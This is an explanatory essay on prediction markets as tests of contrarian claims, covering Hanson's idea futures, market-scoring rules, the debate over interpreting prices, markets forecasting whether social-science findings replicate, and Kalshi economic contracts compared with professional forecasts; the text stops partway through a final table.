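# Prediction Markets as Tests of Contrarian Claims and of Forecasters' Track Records

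## How a prediction market turns disagreement into a probability

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts whose payoff depends on a future event or on a fact that nobody has yet established. The usual contract pays $1 if a stated outcome occurs and nothing if it does not. People commonly read a price of 35 cents as a 35% chance of that outcome. The contract's rules govern settlement, the decision on which side gets paid. Economists and political scientists at the University of Iowa ran an early research market on the 1988 US presidential election. Today's large exchanges are much newer. Polymarket dates from 2020, and Kalshi dates from 2021, as does Manifold, where people trade mostly with play money.

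Anyone who thinks the accepted view is wrong can buy a contract that pays out if that view is wrong. The purchase moves the price, and settlement leaves a record of who was right. How well this tests dissent depends on what the price measures, and economists have disagreed about that.

### Hanson's complaint about science

The case for betting on disputed scientific claims goes back to Robin Hanson's 1990 conference paper *Could Gambling Save Science*, published in *Social Epistemology* in 1995. Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, thought universities reward academics "mainly for telling a good story, rather than for being right". Publications, grants and tenure depend on what other insiders think today. A scholar who backs an unpopular idea and is proved right twenty years later may already have lost their job.

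Hanson proposed settling such disagreements by betting, and he had a precedent from about 1651. Chemical physicians, whom the British medical schools barred from teaching, challenged the established doctors to divide 200 or 500 sick poor people between them by lot. Each side would treat its half, and the side with fewer funerals would win 300 florins. Hanson wanted a standing market in such bets, called "idea futures", with prices that newspapers could print as the current state of opinion.

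Alfred Wegener published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an intellectual outcast in 1930. The theory won general acceptance only decades later. In Hanson's scenario, Wegener opens a market on the theory, to be judged by a group of geologists in a century, and offers a token bet at 1-to-4 odds, implying that the theory has at least a 20% chance of being right. Opponents who think 20% is too high can bet against the theory to push the price down, but ridicule alone doesn't change it. Colleagues who find drift plausible but keep quiet to protect their careers have a reason to buy. If later evidence favors the theory, Wegener or his children can sell at a profit without waiting for the judges.

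Hanson conceded that it is difficult to hold a bet for a century. A question that takes ten years to settle should produce daily price swings about as large as a stock's, enough to keep traders interested. Over longer periods, the extra return from being right becomes very small, and someone might keep the price wrong, hoping that other traders lose patience first. So the scheme is weakest for slow, fundamental disputes like Wegener's. To avoid relying on a judge in the distant future, Osipov and Osipov (2026) propose a related play-money market, joined to a chat, that settles itself. They argue that it can reach an equilibrium in which experts share what they know and trade as though the truth decided the payout.

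A disputed scientific claim gets a busy market only if a crowd finds it entertaining or a sponsor pays for it. Hanson imagined a foundation that subsidises a market on the mass of the neutrino. In his example, a laboratory spends about $300,000 on an experiment, quietly buys the contracts its result favours, publishes, and sells once the price has moved, for a gain of $400,000. In the Cato Institute's podcast interview *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, Hanson observed that Kalshi and Polymarket instead earn their money from traders who want fun or insurance, and little from people who want answers. The host estimated that 80 to 90% of trades are in sports, politics or crypto.

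### Contracts, order books and market makers

An exchange creates contracts in pairs. It can sell a pair for $1, with one contract paying $1 if it rains on Monday and the other paying $1 if it does not. Exactly one will pay, so the exchange runs no risk. Someone who doubts it will rain can buy the pair, sell the "rain" contract for 32 cents, and keep the other at a net cost of 68 cents.

Most real-money exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book. *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* (Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues, 1992) describes the one at Iowa. Offers to buy are queued from the highest price down and offers to sell from the lowest price up, with earlier offers first when prices are equal. When a new offer to buy is at or above the lowest price in the selling queue, a trade takes place at that selling price. A waiting offer is called a limit order, and an order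 that accepts one is called a market order.

This arrangement needs two people willing to trade at about the same time. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, describes how it fails when only one person has any information about an event and all the others are aware of their own ignorance. Nobody takes the other side, so the price never reflects what that person knows. An automated market maker solves this problem with a program that always quotes a price, raising it as people buy and lowering it as they sell.

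Hanson's version grew out of scoring rules, which pay a forecaster according to the probability she reported and what then happened. In a market scoring rule anyone may replace the current probability with a new one, and receives the score of the new report minus the score of the old. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, works out the logarithmic form. A trader who moves the price from p to r receives:

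- b·ln(r/p) if the event happens
- b·ln((1−r)/(1−p)) if it does not

The sponsor chooses b, which fixes how much money it takes to move the price.

Suppose the price is 0.20 and a dissenter moves it to 0.50. She loses b·ln(0.8/0.5), about 0.47b, if the event does not happen, and gains b·ln(0.5/0.2), about 0.92b, if it does. With b at $100, she has in effect paid $47 for 139 contracts, at prices rising from 20 to 50 cents and averaging 34. The trade is profitable on average if the true chance exceeds 34%. If she believes the chance is 50%, she expects a profit of about $22 and has no reason to buy more, because the next contract would cost more than she thinks it is worth.

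An opponent who then moves the price back to 0.20 gains $47 if the event doesn't happen and loses $92 if it does. This exactly offsets the dissenter's bet, so the sponsor owes nothing on balance. The sponsor pays only for the difference between the first price and the last, however many people trade in between. A sponsor who opens this market at 0.20, and believes that figure, expects to lose at most about $50 and can never lose more than $161.

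Manifold has used a different formula, described in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025). The program holds a stock of "yes" and "no" shares and keeps the product of the two numbers constant. Suppose it holds 100 of each, which gives a price of 0.50. A trader pays in 25 points, which the program turns into 25 new shares of each kind. It then gives the trader 45 "yes" shares, leaving 80 "yes" and 125 "no", because 80 times 125 restores the original product of 10,000. The price rises to 125/205, or 0.61. As with Hanson's rule, each further share costs more than the last, so a trader with a strong opinion has to pay more and more to keep moving the price.

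### Whose belief is the price?

When many people trade, the price ends up somewhere among their beliefs, at a point that depends on how each of them bets. Traders who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth follow the Kelly criterion, staking a fraction of their money that grows with the gap between their belief and the price. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves that if everyone bets this way, the price equals the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth.

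Suppose nine traders with $100 each believe an event has a 20% chance, and a tenth with $300 believes it has an 80% chance. Their average belief is 26%. If they all bet by the Kelly rule, the price is the average weighted by wealth, (900 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.8)/1,200, or 0.35. At that price the dissenter stakes about $208 of her $300. Settlement multiplies each trader's wealth by the probability the trader gave the actual outcome, divided by that outcome's price. For the dissenter, this is 0.8/0.35 if the event happens and 0.2/0.65 if it does not.

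| | Before settlement | If the event happens | If it does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dissenter's wealth | $300 | $686 | $92 |
| Wealth of each of the other nine | $100 | $57 | $123 |
| Price if the same people hold the same beliefs about the next question | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.25 |

The traders in the table keep the same beliefs throughout, so the next price differs only because money has moved towards whoever gave the outcome the higher probability. The arithmetic is the same as Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs given evidence, with each trader's share of the money used as the prior probability that this trader is right. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 such traders with fixed, random beliefs about a repeated event, and over 150 rounds the price followed the observed frequency very closely.

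They also prove a guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes. They measure errors by log loss, the logarithm of one over the probability given to what happened. The market's total loss exceeds any trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the money. The dissenter starts with a quarter of the money, so the market's total loss over her whole career can exceed hers by at most ln 4, about 1.4.

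The result rests on the strong assumptions that traders ignore the price when forming their beliefs and bet the full Kelly amount. A more cautious trader who bets half that amount affects the price as though she had half the wealth. If the dissenter did this, the price would be 0.29. The price also gives wealthier traders more weight, regardless of how they got their money. Hanson answered the concern about rich traders by saying that "to use market influence one must risk losing it", which is true over many questions but offers little reassurance about a single one. After one win, the dissenter holds 57% of the money in the market, even if she was guessing.

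### Manski's objection

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2005), the economist Charles Manski argued that reading prices as probabilities had no proper foundation. He considered risk-neutral traders, who care only about expected profit and so put their whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. The price then equals the share of the money held by traders who think the event's probability is higher than the price.

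With the same ten traders, this gives a price of 0.25. The dissenter spends $300 on 1,200 contracts at 25 cents, and the other nine spend $900 on 1,200 opposite contracts at 75 cents. Beliefs and budgets are the same as before, but the price is ten points lower. It would still be 0.25 if the dissenter believed 30% or 99%, because it depends only on how much money is on each side.

More generally, Manski showed that at a price of π the average belief can lie between π² and 2π − π². A price of 0.50 is compatible with an average from 25% to 75%. The range is narrower near the extremes, and at a price of 0.05 the average must be below 10%.

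Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that Manski had picked the worst case. They showed that under log utility the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth if beliefs vary with wealth. Under the other attitudes to risk they tried, with beliefs spread evenly over a ten-point range, the price was typically within a percentage point of the average belief. The gap grew as beliefs spread out and as the price approached $0 or $1. Traders who are less risk-averse than log utility implies pull prices towards 50 cents. This overprices unlikely outcomes and produces the favourite–longshot bias, the tendency of bets on unlikely outcomes to return less than bets on likely ones. More risk-averse traders can produce the reverse.

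In an American football contest, about 1,320 players per game estimated each team's probability of winning, and their average estimate was close to the price on a betting exchange.

In the final version of his paper, Manski accepts the log-utility result but still argues that the price depends on beliefs, budgets and risk attitudes together. Later theory supports this. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) finds that traders with exponential utility, whose appetite for risk does not change with wealth, bring the price to the geometric mean of their beliefs.

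Wolfers and Zitzewitz seem to be right about ordinary questions, since opinions on a football match cluster. But they warn that their reassurance may fail when opinions split as they can on a contrarian claim, with nine people at 20% and one at 80%. In the example above, changing only how people bet moves the price by ten points. It is easier to drop the claim about average belief. *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called Manski's paper something of a red herring because supporters of these markets claim that prices predict events well. Prices can do that without matching the average belief, but whether they do needs to be tested against outcomes.

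### Marginal traders, and why anyone trades

Forsythe and colleagues faced a similar puzzle at Iowa, where a market with clearly biased traders produced an accurate forecast. Its contracts paid $2.50 times a candidate's share of the vote, so prices gave an expected vote share, and in 1988 they predicted George Bush's winning margin to within one percentage point. Yet after the third debate, 80% of Michael Dukakis's supporters thought their side had done better, compared with 22% of Bush's supporters, and each camp tended to buy its own candidate's shares.

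Their explanation is the marginal-trader hypothesis. Although the average participant is biased, the price depends on active, profit-seeking traders who buy when bias pushes it too low and sell when bias pushes it too high. To identify these traders, Forsythe and colleagues looked for people who repeatedly left limit orders within two cents of the going price or had such orders accepted. Of 192 traders, 22 qualified. They had invested $56 on average, compared with $21 for the rest, and earned a median return of 9.6%, compared with zero. Their trades showed no sign of favouring their own candidate.

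This evidence is suggestive, but the sample is small. Traders who post offers to both buy and sell also earn the gap between the two prices, so some of that 9.6% may come from the gap rather than from better judgement. The hypothesis also requires the clear-headed minority to have enough money, because in the Kelly model a well-informed trader with a tiny budget barely moves the price. Polymarket's public trading records now let economists look for such a minority on a much larger scale.

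Errors can last when nobody has both the money and the knowledge to correct them. In an experiment across 817 Manifold markets, Rasooly and Rozzi placed bets that randomly moved prices up or down by five percentage points, leaving a control group untouched. Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the rest was still visible after 60 days. Prices recovered better in markets with more traders and in those where people could check the price against another exchange. A follow-up using a Manifold currency redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results.

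It is harder to explain why the marginal trader finds anyone to trade with. One trader's gain is another's loss, so if a well-informed stranger offers to sell you a contract at 35 cents, the offer is itself a reason to think the contract is worth less. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that rational people who start from common assumptions, and have already insured whatever risks they wanted to insure, should refuse to bet with each other even when they hold private information.

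Forsythe and colleagues attribute betting to novelty, a taste for risk, and people's confidence in their own information, reading of the news or skill at trading. In the Cato interview, Hanson repeated the poker player's rule that if you cannot see the fool at the table, you are the fool. A subsidised market maker gives informed traders a better reason to bet, because the sponsor's money lets them profit as a group. Without a subsidy, speculation needs people who each think the other is mistaken. The dissenting views reflected in the price therefore come disproportionately from confident people, and only the outcomes of many bets can show which of them had good reason to disagree.

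### Against the experts, or against the price

Hanson remarked that anyone who makes a trade is saying the consensus is probably wrong. The consensus in this case is the market price, so a trader who bets against it isn't necessarily betting against expert opinion.

Hanson's own example shows that a bettor can disagree with the experts without disagreeing with the market price. Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unorthodox theory of long-term weather cycles, began betting on the weather in 1988 with the bookmaker William Hill, which took its odds from the official British forecasters. By Hanson's account, Corbyn won 80% of about 25 bets a month over six months. While the odds copied the official forecast, each of these bets went against both the experts and the price. William Hill then adjusted the odds because it kept losing. After that, a bettor could agree with Corbyn over the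 official forecasters and still have no reason to bet.

A forecaster can think a claim is more likely than specialists do but less likely than the market price implies. Suppose specialists give a claim a 5% chance, the market price is 40 cents, and a geologist thinks the right figure is 30%. Her estimate is far above her colleagues', but because it is below the market price, she expects to profit by selling. If the claim fails, she makes money even though the specialists were closer to the truth than she was.

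### Scoring a forecaster

Counting wins is not enough to judge a record of such bets. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. Discrimination is how well her forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still have no discrimination.

If the home side wins five of ten matches, a forecaster who gives it a 50% chance every time is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish one match from another. Another forecaster gives the home side 80% in five of the matches, of which it wins four, and 20% in the other five, of which it wins one. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts are far more useful because they show which matches the home side is more likely to win.

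The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, distinguishes the two forecasters. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, so lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores 0.25 and the second 0.16. Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects to score 0.21 by saying so and 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%.

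Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, calls calibration "kind of a dumb standard" for this reason. He imagines a market that names the winner of every game with certainty and is wrong 1% of the time. Its calibration is slightly off, because the outcomes it calls certain happen only 99% of the time, but its Brier score is 0.01. Decker uses a standard decomposition of the Brier score, which is miscalibration minus discrimination plus the uncertainty of the questions themselves. For the second forecaster above, that is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16.

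The last term matters when comparing forecasters. If 1% of a set of events happen, someone who gives every event a 1% chance scores about 0.01 without distinguishing the events that happen from those that don't. A low Brier score may only reflect easy questions, so a forecaster's score needs to be compared with a benchmark on the same questions at the same time. The market price is often the best benchmark available.

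A Kelly bettor's wealth measures how her forecasts compare with the market's. Each settled question multiplies her wealth by the probability she gave the actual outcome, divided by the probability the market gave it. The logarithm of her wealth's total growth is therefore her total log-score advantage over the market price. A trader whose probabilities always match the price ends with the money she started with, however accurate the price was.

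## Markets on whether published findings replicate

The closest trial of Hanson's proposal began in psychology in 2012, when researchers started betting on whether a published result would hold up if somebody repeated the study. This question suits a market much better than continental drift does, because the answer is known within a few years and the organisers can write the settlement rule in advance.

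Nearly every finding in these markets was statistically significant, meaning its p-value was below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. Journals treat a significant result as evidence that the effect exists, so someone who sells a contract on its replication at 25 cents is making a contrarian bet against the published literature. The traders are mostly academics.

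### One market from start to finish

The Social Science Replication Project repeated 21 experiments published in *Science* and *Nature* between 2010 and 2015. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) describes the project's prediction market and three similar ones. The project team chose one finding from each paper, normally the most important result in the first study that reported a significant effect, and picked at random if several were equally central. The team asked the original authors to comment on each replication plan.

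The team then recruited researchers through mailing lists and Twitter. Each recruit estimated in a survey the probability that each finding would replicate, and received $50 in tokens to trade with. Recruits could read the original papers and the replication plans. The organisers told them each replication's statistical power, the chance that it would detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists.

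For two weeks the recruits traded contracts that paid one token if a finding replicated. An automated market maker set the prices by Hanson's logarithmic rule, with the liquidity parameter b at 100. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) used the same value for a later market in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. At that value, spending ten tokens on one study's contracts raises their price from 0.50 to about 0.55.

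The replications had two stages. The team first collected enough data for a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters the size of the original. If the finding failed to replicate, the team added enough participants for a 90% chance of detecting an effect half the size of the original. A finding counted as replicated if the new effect went in the same direction and had a p-value below 0.05. The organisers then settled the contracts and exchanged tokens for money. Thirteen of the 21 findings replicated. The final price was on the correct side of 0.50 for 18 of the 21, the best result of any of these markets.

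### The record from 2015 to 2026

Anna Dreber, an economist at the Stockholm School of Economics, and her co-workers ran the first markets in 2012 and 2014, on findings from three psychology journals. They published the results in 2015. Final prices correctly predicted the outcomes of 71% of the 41 completed replications, and a survey of the same traders correctly predicted 58%.

Gordon and colleagues pooled these markets with the one on *Science* and *Nature*, one on 18 economics experiments, and one on 24 psychology findings from Many Labs 2, a project in which many laboratories repeated each study. Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021) report in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* that the pooled markets were right on 76 of 104 findings and the surveys on 68 of 103. The surveys' total is lower because one psychology finding had no usable survey forecast. Without that finding,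 the markets were right on 75 of 103, still 73%.

Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, tried harder material. They took 100 claims from papers that researchers had posted in the spring of 2020, before peer review, and obtained 29 replications with adequate power, of which 19 succeeded. The market team opened each claim at a price based on its p-value:

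- 0.80 if the p-value was at most 0.001
- 0.40 if it was above 0.001 and at most 0.01
- 0.30 if it was higher still

These opening prices classified 76% of the claims correctly. After an average of 16 people had traded on each claim, the prices classified 69% correctly. The difference is only two claims out of 29, too few to show that trading made the forecasts worse. But there is no sign that trading improved on the opening prices, which came from a formula that takes seconds to apply.

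The largest effort is SCORE, which began in 2019 with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. It sampled claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. Tyner and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that 49% of the 164 papers they tested replicated by the usual criterion. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

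Two teams forecast SCORE's replications. Replication Markets used surveys and trading, while repliCATS used structured discussion. Each member of a small repliCATS group privately writes down an estimate, reads the others' anonymous estimates and reasons, discusses them with the group, and then makes a second private estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates.

Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, scored both teams on 37 replications. Replication Markets classified a median of 73% correctly (range 68 to 76% across measures), and repliCATS a median of 68% (range 59 to 78%). The Center for Open Science's press release, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), lists the two best figures in an order that credits the 78% to Replication Markets,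 but the ranges show that it belongs to repliCATS. The gap between 76% and 78% amounts to one claim out of 37. The teams tied on discrimination, the chance that a claim that replicated had a higher forecast than one that failed, with a median of 0.76 each.

Charles Twardy, who led Replication Markets, wrote in *Predicting replicability* (2021), a blog post on the pooled results, that 80 to 90% accuracy should be possible, partly because the earlier markets were one-off events that gave traders no feedback. Even his team's best measure fell short of that range.

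*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covers classic findings in social psychology and decision making that students and early-career researchers tried to replicate. The average final market price implied that 70% would replicate, and 57% did.

| Findings | Average final price | Replicated | Market correct | Survey correct | Same answer for every finding |
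| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 from psychology journals | 0.56 | 15 | 28 | 23 | 25 |
| 18 from economics | 0.75 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 24 from Many Labs 2 | 0.64 | 11 | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| 21 from *Science* and *Nature* | 0.63 | 13 | 18 | 18 | 13 |
| 29 from COVID-19 preprints | 0.62 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| 28 classic findings | 0.70 | 16 | 18 | 18 | 16 |

### What 73% is worth

The last column of the table gives the score for always predicting whichever outcome turned out to be more common in a project. This requires hindsight, since nobody knew in 2012 that most of the psychology findings would fail. This strategy gets 97 of the 160 findings right, compared with 113 for the markets and 107 for the surveys. In economics the market did no better than predicting that every finding would replicate, and on the COVID-19 preprints it got one more claim right.

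Brier scores for the 28 classic findings don't make the forecasts look any better. The market scored 0.22 and the survey 0.24, while giving every finding a 57% chance, a figure again chosen with hindsight, would have scored 0.245.

A finding's p-value is available before anyone bets. In the pooled data, 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021), an analysis on a psychology blog, turns this into a rule that predicts success for findings with p-values below 0.005 and failure for those above it. The rule gets 74 of the 103 findings right, one fewer than the markets. The cut-off comes from an earlier proposal to tighten the standard for significance, so nobody had tuned it to these results.

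Market prices seem to contain information that the p-values lack. When Replication Index used both to predict the outcomes, each contributed independently. The markets and the p-value rule also make different mistakes. The rule predicted 54 failures and was right about 39. Prices fell below 0.50 for only 31 findings, and 28 of those failed.

When these researchers' trading priced a published finding below 0.50, the finding nearly always failed to replicate. This is strong evidence for the contrarian side, but 25 of the 53 findings that failed were priced at 0.50 or more, so the traders missed almost half of the failures. Also, 27 of the 31 findings priced below 0.50 were in social psychology, where two-thirds of all the findings failed.

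Traders may get much of their skill from reading the original statistics. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, people without a psychology doctorate classified 59% of 27 findings correctly from descriptions alone, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. Viganola and colleagues ran a market without such evidence, on 22 hypotheses that applied established theories to a new online game. Both the market and the survey were right only half the time. This is consistent with traders relying on the original statistics, but it is weak evidence because only 39 people traded and the threshold for counting a hypothesis as supported was high.

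If the useful information is mostly in the paper, software should be able to extract it. Early results suggested that it could. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019) describes a statistical model that was about 70% accurate. But *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that SCORE's automated systems, one of them a market in which bots traded with each other, failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that did not.

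The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that no team in the first round of this public contest beat 0.25, the Brier score for answering 50% every time. In the second round, every team's best model beat it.

### Does betting add anything to asking?

Gordon and colleagues compare the markets only with survey answers from people who also traded, so the two methods draw on the same knowledge. They find no significant difference between the markets' 75 correct answers and the surveys' 68. But their test treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of findings, and comparing the methods finding by finding favors the markets more. Their counts imply that the market and survey fell on opposite sides of 50% for 11 findings, and that the market was right about nine of them. Coin flips would get at least nine of 11 right about 3% of the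 time.

They also report that the markets had a smaller average absolute error (the gap between forecast and outcome) than the surveys, 0.384 compared with 0.423. The difference is statistically significant, but forecasters can lower their expected absolute error by exaggerating. Someone who believes a finding has a 70% chance of replicating expects an error of 0.42 if she reports 70%, but only 0.30 if she reports 100%. Market prices were more extreme than average survey answers in all four projects, so they had an advantage on this measure whether or not they contained more information.

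The markets' lead is smaller on the Brier score, which forecasters cannot expect to improve by exaggerating. Holzmeister and colleagues report 0.188 for their market and 0.202 for their survey, and Chandrashekar and colleagues report 0.22 and 0.24. Both differences favour the market, but neither is statistically significant. Survey forecasts can also be made more extreme without betting. When Gordon and colleagues converted each answer to a yes or no and used the share of yeses as the forecast, the survey's absolute error fell to 0.39, almost the same as the markets'.

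About 65% of the total reduction in the markets' error came in the first hour of trading, and late trades moved prices without making them consistently more accurate. This is roughly what one would expect if traders arrive with opinions, trade on them, and then learn little from each other.

Overall, betting probably has a small advantage over a survey, but it costs more. Even that advantage is uncertain because the survey came first in all these projects. Chandrashekar and colleagues point out that people who know they are about to trade may answer a survey more carefully, and they suggest randomising the order.

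Expertise seems to help less than expected in judging whether findings will replicate. In the COVID-19 study, the repliCATS team ran its discussions with 98 experienced participants, mostly graduate students and academics, and with 88 undergraduates. The experienced group classified 61% of the claims correctly and the undergraduates 69%. Neither group had special knowledge of the subjects, which ranged from pandemic humour in Italy to disease severity among older Mexicans.

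Final market prices and average survey answers were closely correlated (0.85) across the 103 pooled findings, which also limits what these studies can show about dissent. When traders priced a finding low, they were making a bet against the literature that most of the surveyed researchers would have found reasonable. These markets have not tested the case Hanson cared about, a lone scholar whose colleagues all think she is wrong.

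### Why the prices run high

In the pooled data, the average final price was 0.63, while 49% of the findings replicated. Survey respondents were nearly as optimistic, at 61%. The choice of participants is unlikely to explain this optimism. Traders in the first psychology markets overestimated the replication rate by 18 percentage points, even though one would expect them to be sceptical. They came mainly from the mailing lists of the replication project itself and of the Open Science Framework, a platform for sharing research plans and data.

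Part of the explanation may be that the replications were too small. Journals prefer significant results, and a study often reaches significance partly by luck, so published effects tend to be larger than the real ones. The early psychology and economics replications had about a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Gordon and colleagues note that some of the failures may therefore be false negatives. The *Science* and *Nature* project used larger samples to guard against this, and its average price almost exactly matched the replication rate. But Many Labs 2 also used very large samples, with a stricter threshold for success, and its prices were 19 points too high.

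Traders also overlooked evidence outside the paper they were betting on. Replication Index gives the example of a 1991 study, which found that asking people about their marriage first changes how they rate their life as a whole. A 2005 review had already shown that the typical effect was much smaller than the original study reported. The market still gave the finding a 72% chance of replicating, and the replication failed.

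Anyone who had noticed the general optimism could have profited from it. Selling one contract at the final price in each of the 103 markets would have brought in about 65 tokens and paid out 50 at settlement. This contrarian bet would have required no opinion about any particular study. Nobody corrected the error, perhaps because of the lack of feedback that Twardy mentioned. Traders in a one-off market cannot learn from its settlement that they have been too optimistic.

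The bias did not appear in the markets on COVID-19 preprints, where prices averaged 0.62, slightly below the actual rate of 66%. The 13-point gap for the classic findings could be due to chance, since there were only 28 of them.

### Letting prices choose which studies to repeat

Replications are expensive, so forecasts would be most useful for deciding which ones to run. In a decision market, prices determine which studies researchers repeat. But if nobody repeats a study, there is no result to settle the contract on it. Traders who expect a study not to be repeated therefore have no reason to bet on it, and the contract's price carries no information.

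Holzmeister and colleagues tested a solution on 41 online experiments from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They gave each of 162 researchers 100 tokens worth $50 and announced in advance that they would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the 17 in between.

A winning contract on a study in the top or bottom group paid one token. A winning contract on a randomly chosen middle study paid 8.5 tokens, because each middle study had only a 2-in-17 chance of selection. On average, a contract was therefore worth the same wherever its study finished. Traders had a reason to bet on all 41 studies and could not expect to gain by pushing a study into or out of the selected groups.

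The stakes were still small. Suppose a sceptic thinks a finding has a 30% chance of replicating and moves its price from 0.50 to 0.30. Under the logarithmic rule, she loses 51 tokens if it replicates and gains 34 if it fails. Her expected profit is about 8 tokens, or $4. Two such bets would require slightly more than her whole endowment.

Ten of the 12 highest-priced studies replicated, compared with four of the 12 lowest-priced. Prices had implied replication rates of 87% and 30%, and the actual rates were 83% and 33%, so prices did not overestimate replication overall, unlike in the earlier markets. However, the samples are too small to support firm conclusions. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.51, lower than the 0.67 the organisers had expected from testing mostly the highest- and lowest-priced studies. The survey's correlation was nearly as high, at 0.48, and Holzmeister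 and colleagues accept that a simple poll may be a sensible substitute for a market.

Researchers who want to clear false findings from the literature would replicate the studies with the lowest prices, while those who want to learn the most from each replication would choose studies priced near 0.50, where opinion is most uncertain. Holzmeister and colleagues chose the studies with the highest and lowest prices because they wanted to test how well prices predict replication.

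### Thicke's objections

In *Prediction Markets for Science* (2017), Michael Thicke agrees with much of Hanson's complaint about science, including that biased peer review and poorly justified consensus are real problems, but he asks in the subtitle whether the cure is worse than the disease. He objects that a market needs a question precise enough to settle, and that making it precise can subtly change its meaning and mislead people. He also argues that large profits from betting could damage existing scientific institutions and ways of funding research.

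Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in *Compare Institutions To Institutions, Not To Perfection*. He imagines recommending a helicopter to someone who has been told to row to an island. The advocate of rowing objects that helicopters are slower than teleportation, which is true but doesn't help the traveler choose between rowing and flying. Hanson thinks Thicke makes the same mistake by comparing markets with an ideal instead of with the institutions science already has. *Who's afraid of prediction markets?* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, asked whether there was more to the dispute than that.

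Later evidence supports Thicke on the wording of questions. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of successful replication to SCORE's results, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. Holzmeister and colleagues found that the definition could even reverse the ranking of their studies. When they checked whether the new effect fell within the range expected from the original study, six of the 12 highest-priced studies failed, but only three of the 12 lowest-priced ones did. A small original study implies a wide range that almost any new result will fit, so weak studies pass easily.

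The traders bet on statistical significance, and their prices were informative about little else. A finding can replicate reliably because the same flaw in the experiment produces it each time, and then the market pays the traders who bet on it even though the theory is wrong. Hanson could fairly answer that journals already use statistical significance as a stand-in for truth, without publishing any odds.

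His comparison between institutions does favour markets over the literature. A reader who trusted all 103 of the pooled findings would have been right on 50 of them, compared with 75 for someone who followed the market prices. But the p-value rule and the survey get 74 and 68 right at much lower cost, so they are the more relevant alternatives to compare with markets.

The objection about profits remains untested. Sponsors gave each trader the $50 or $100 at stake, so nobody could lose their own money. Chandrashekar and colleagues barred members of the replication team from taking part, a rule that is easy to enforce when the organisers know every trader's name. If the sums were large and the accounts anonymous, the people running a replication could trade on its result before publishing it, as the laboratory does in Hanson's neutrino example, and they might be tempted to influence the result.

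## Market prices against professional forecasters

Economic statistics suit a prediction market better than one-off replications do, because the same questions recur. The US government publishes an inflation rate every month, contracts settle on that figure, and traders who keep misjudging it lose their own money. Banks and research firms also pay economists to forecast the same number, so the market price can be compared with professional forecasts.

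### Kalshi's economic contracts

Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, made the most thorough comparison so far of market prices with professional forecasts. For each statistic, Kalshi lists a series of contracts that each pay $1 if the figure exceeds a given threshold. On 22 July 2025, a contract that would pay if the Federal Reserve's interest rate was above 4% in December last traded at 40 cents, and one for a rate above 4.25% at 22 cents. The difference implies an 18% chance that the rate would end up in the range from 4% to 4.25%. Diercks and colleagues calculated this difference for every pair of neighbouring thresholds to build a daily probability distribution, then took its mean, median and mode (the most likely outcome).

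They used three benchmarks:

- the Bloomberg consensus, a survey of economists shortly before each statistical release
- the New York Fed's Survey of Market Expectations, which asks professionals about interest rates before each Federal Reserve meeting
- fed funds futures, an older market whose prices reflect the average interest rate that traders expect in a given month

The table gives average absolute errors since 2022, in percentage points, on the day of the release or decision. Core inflation leaves out food and energy.

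| | Benchmark | Benchmark's error | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median | Kalshi mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headline inflation | Bloomberg consensus | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation | Bloomberg consensus | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.070 |
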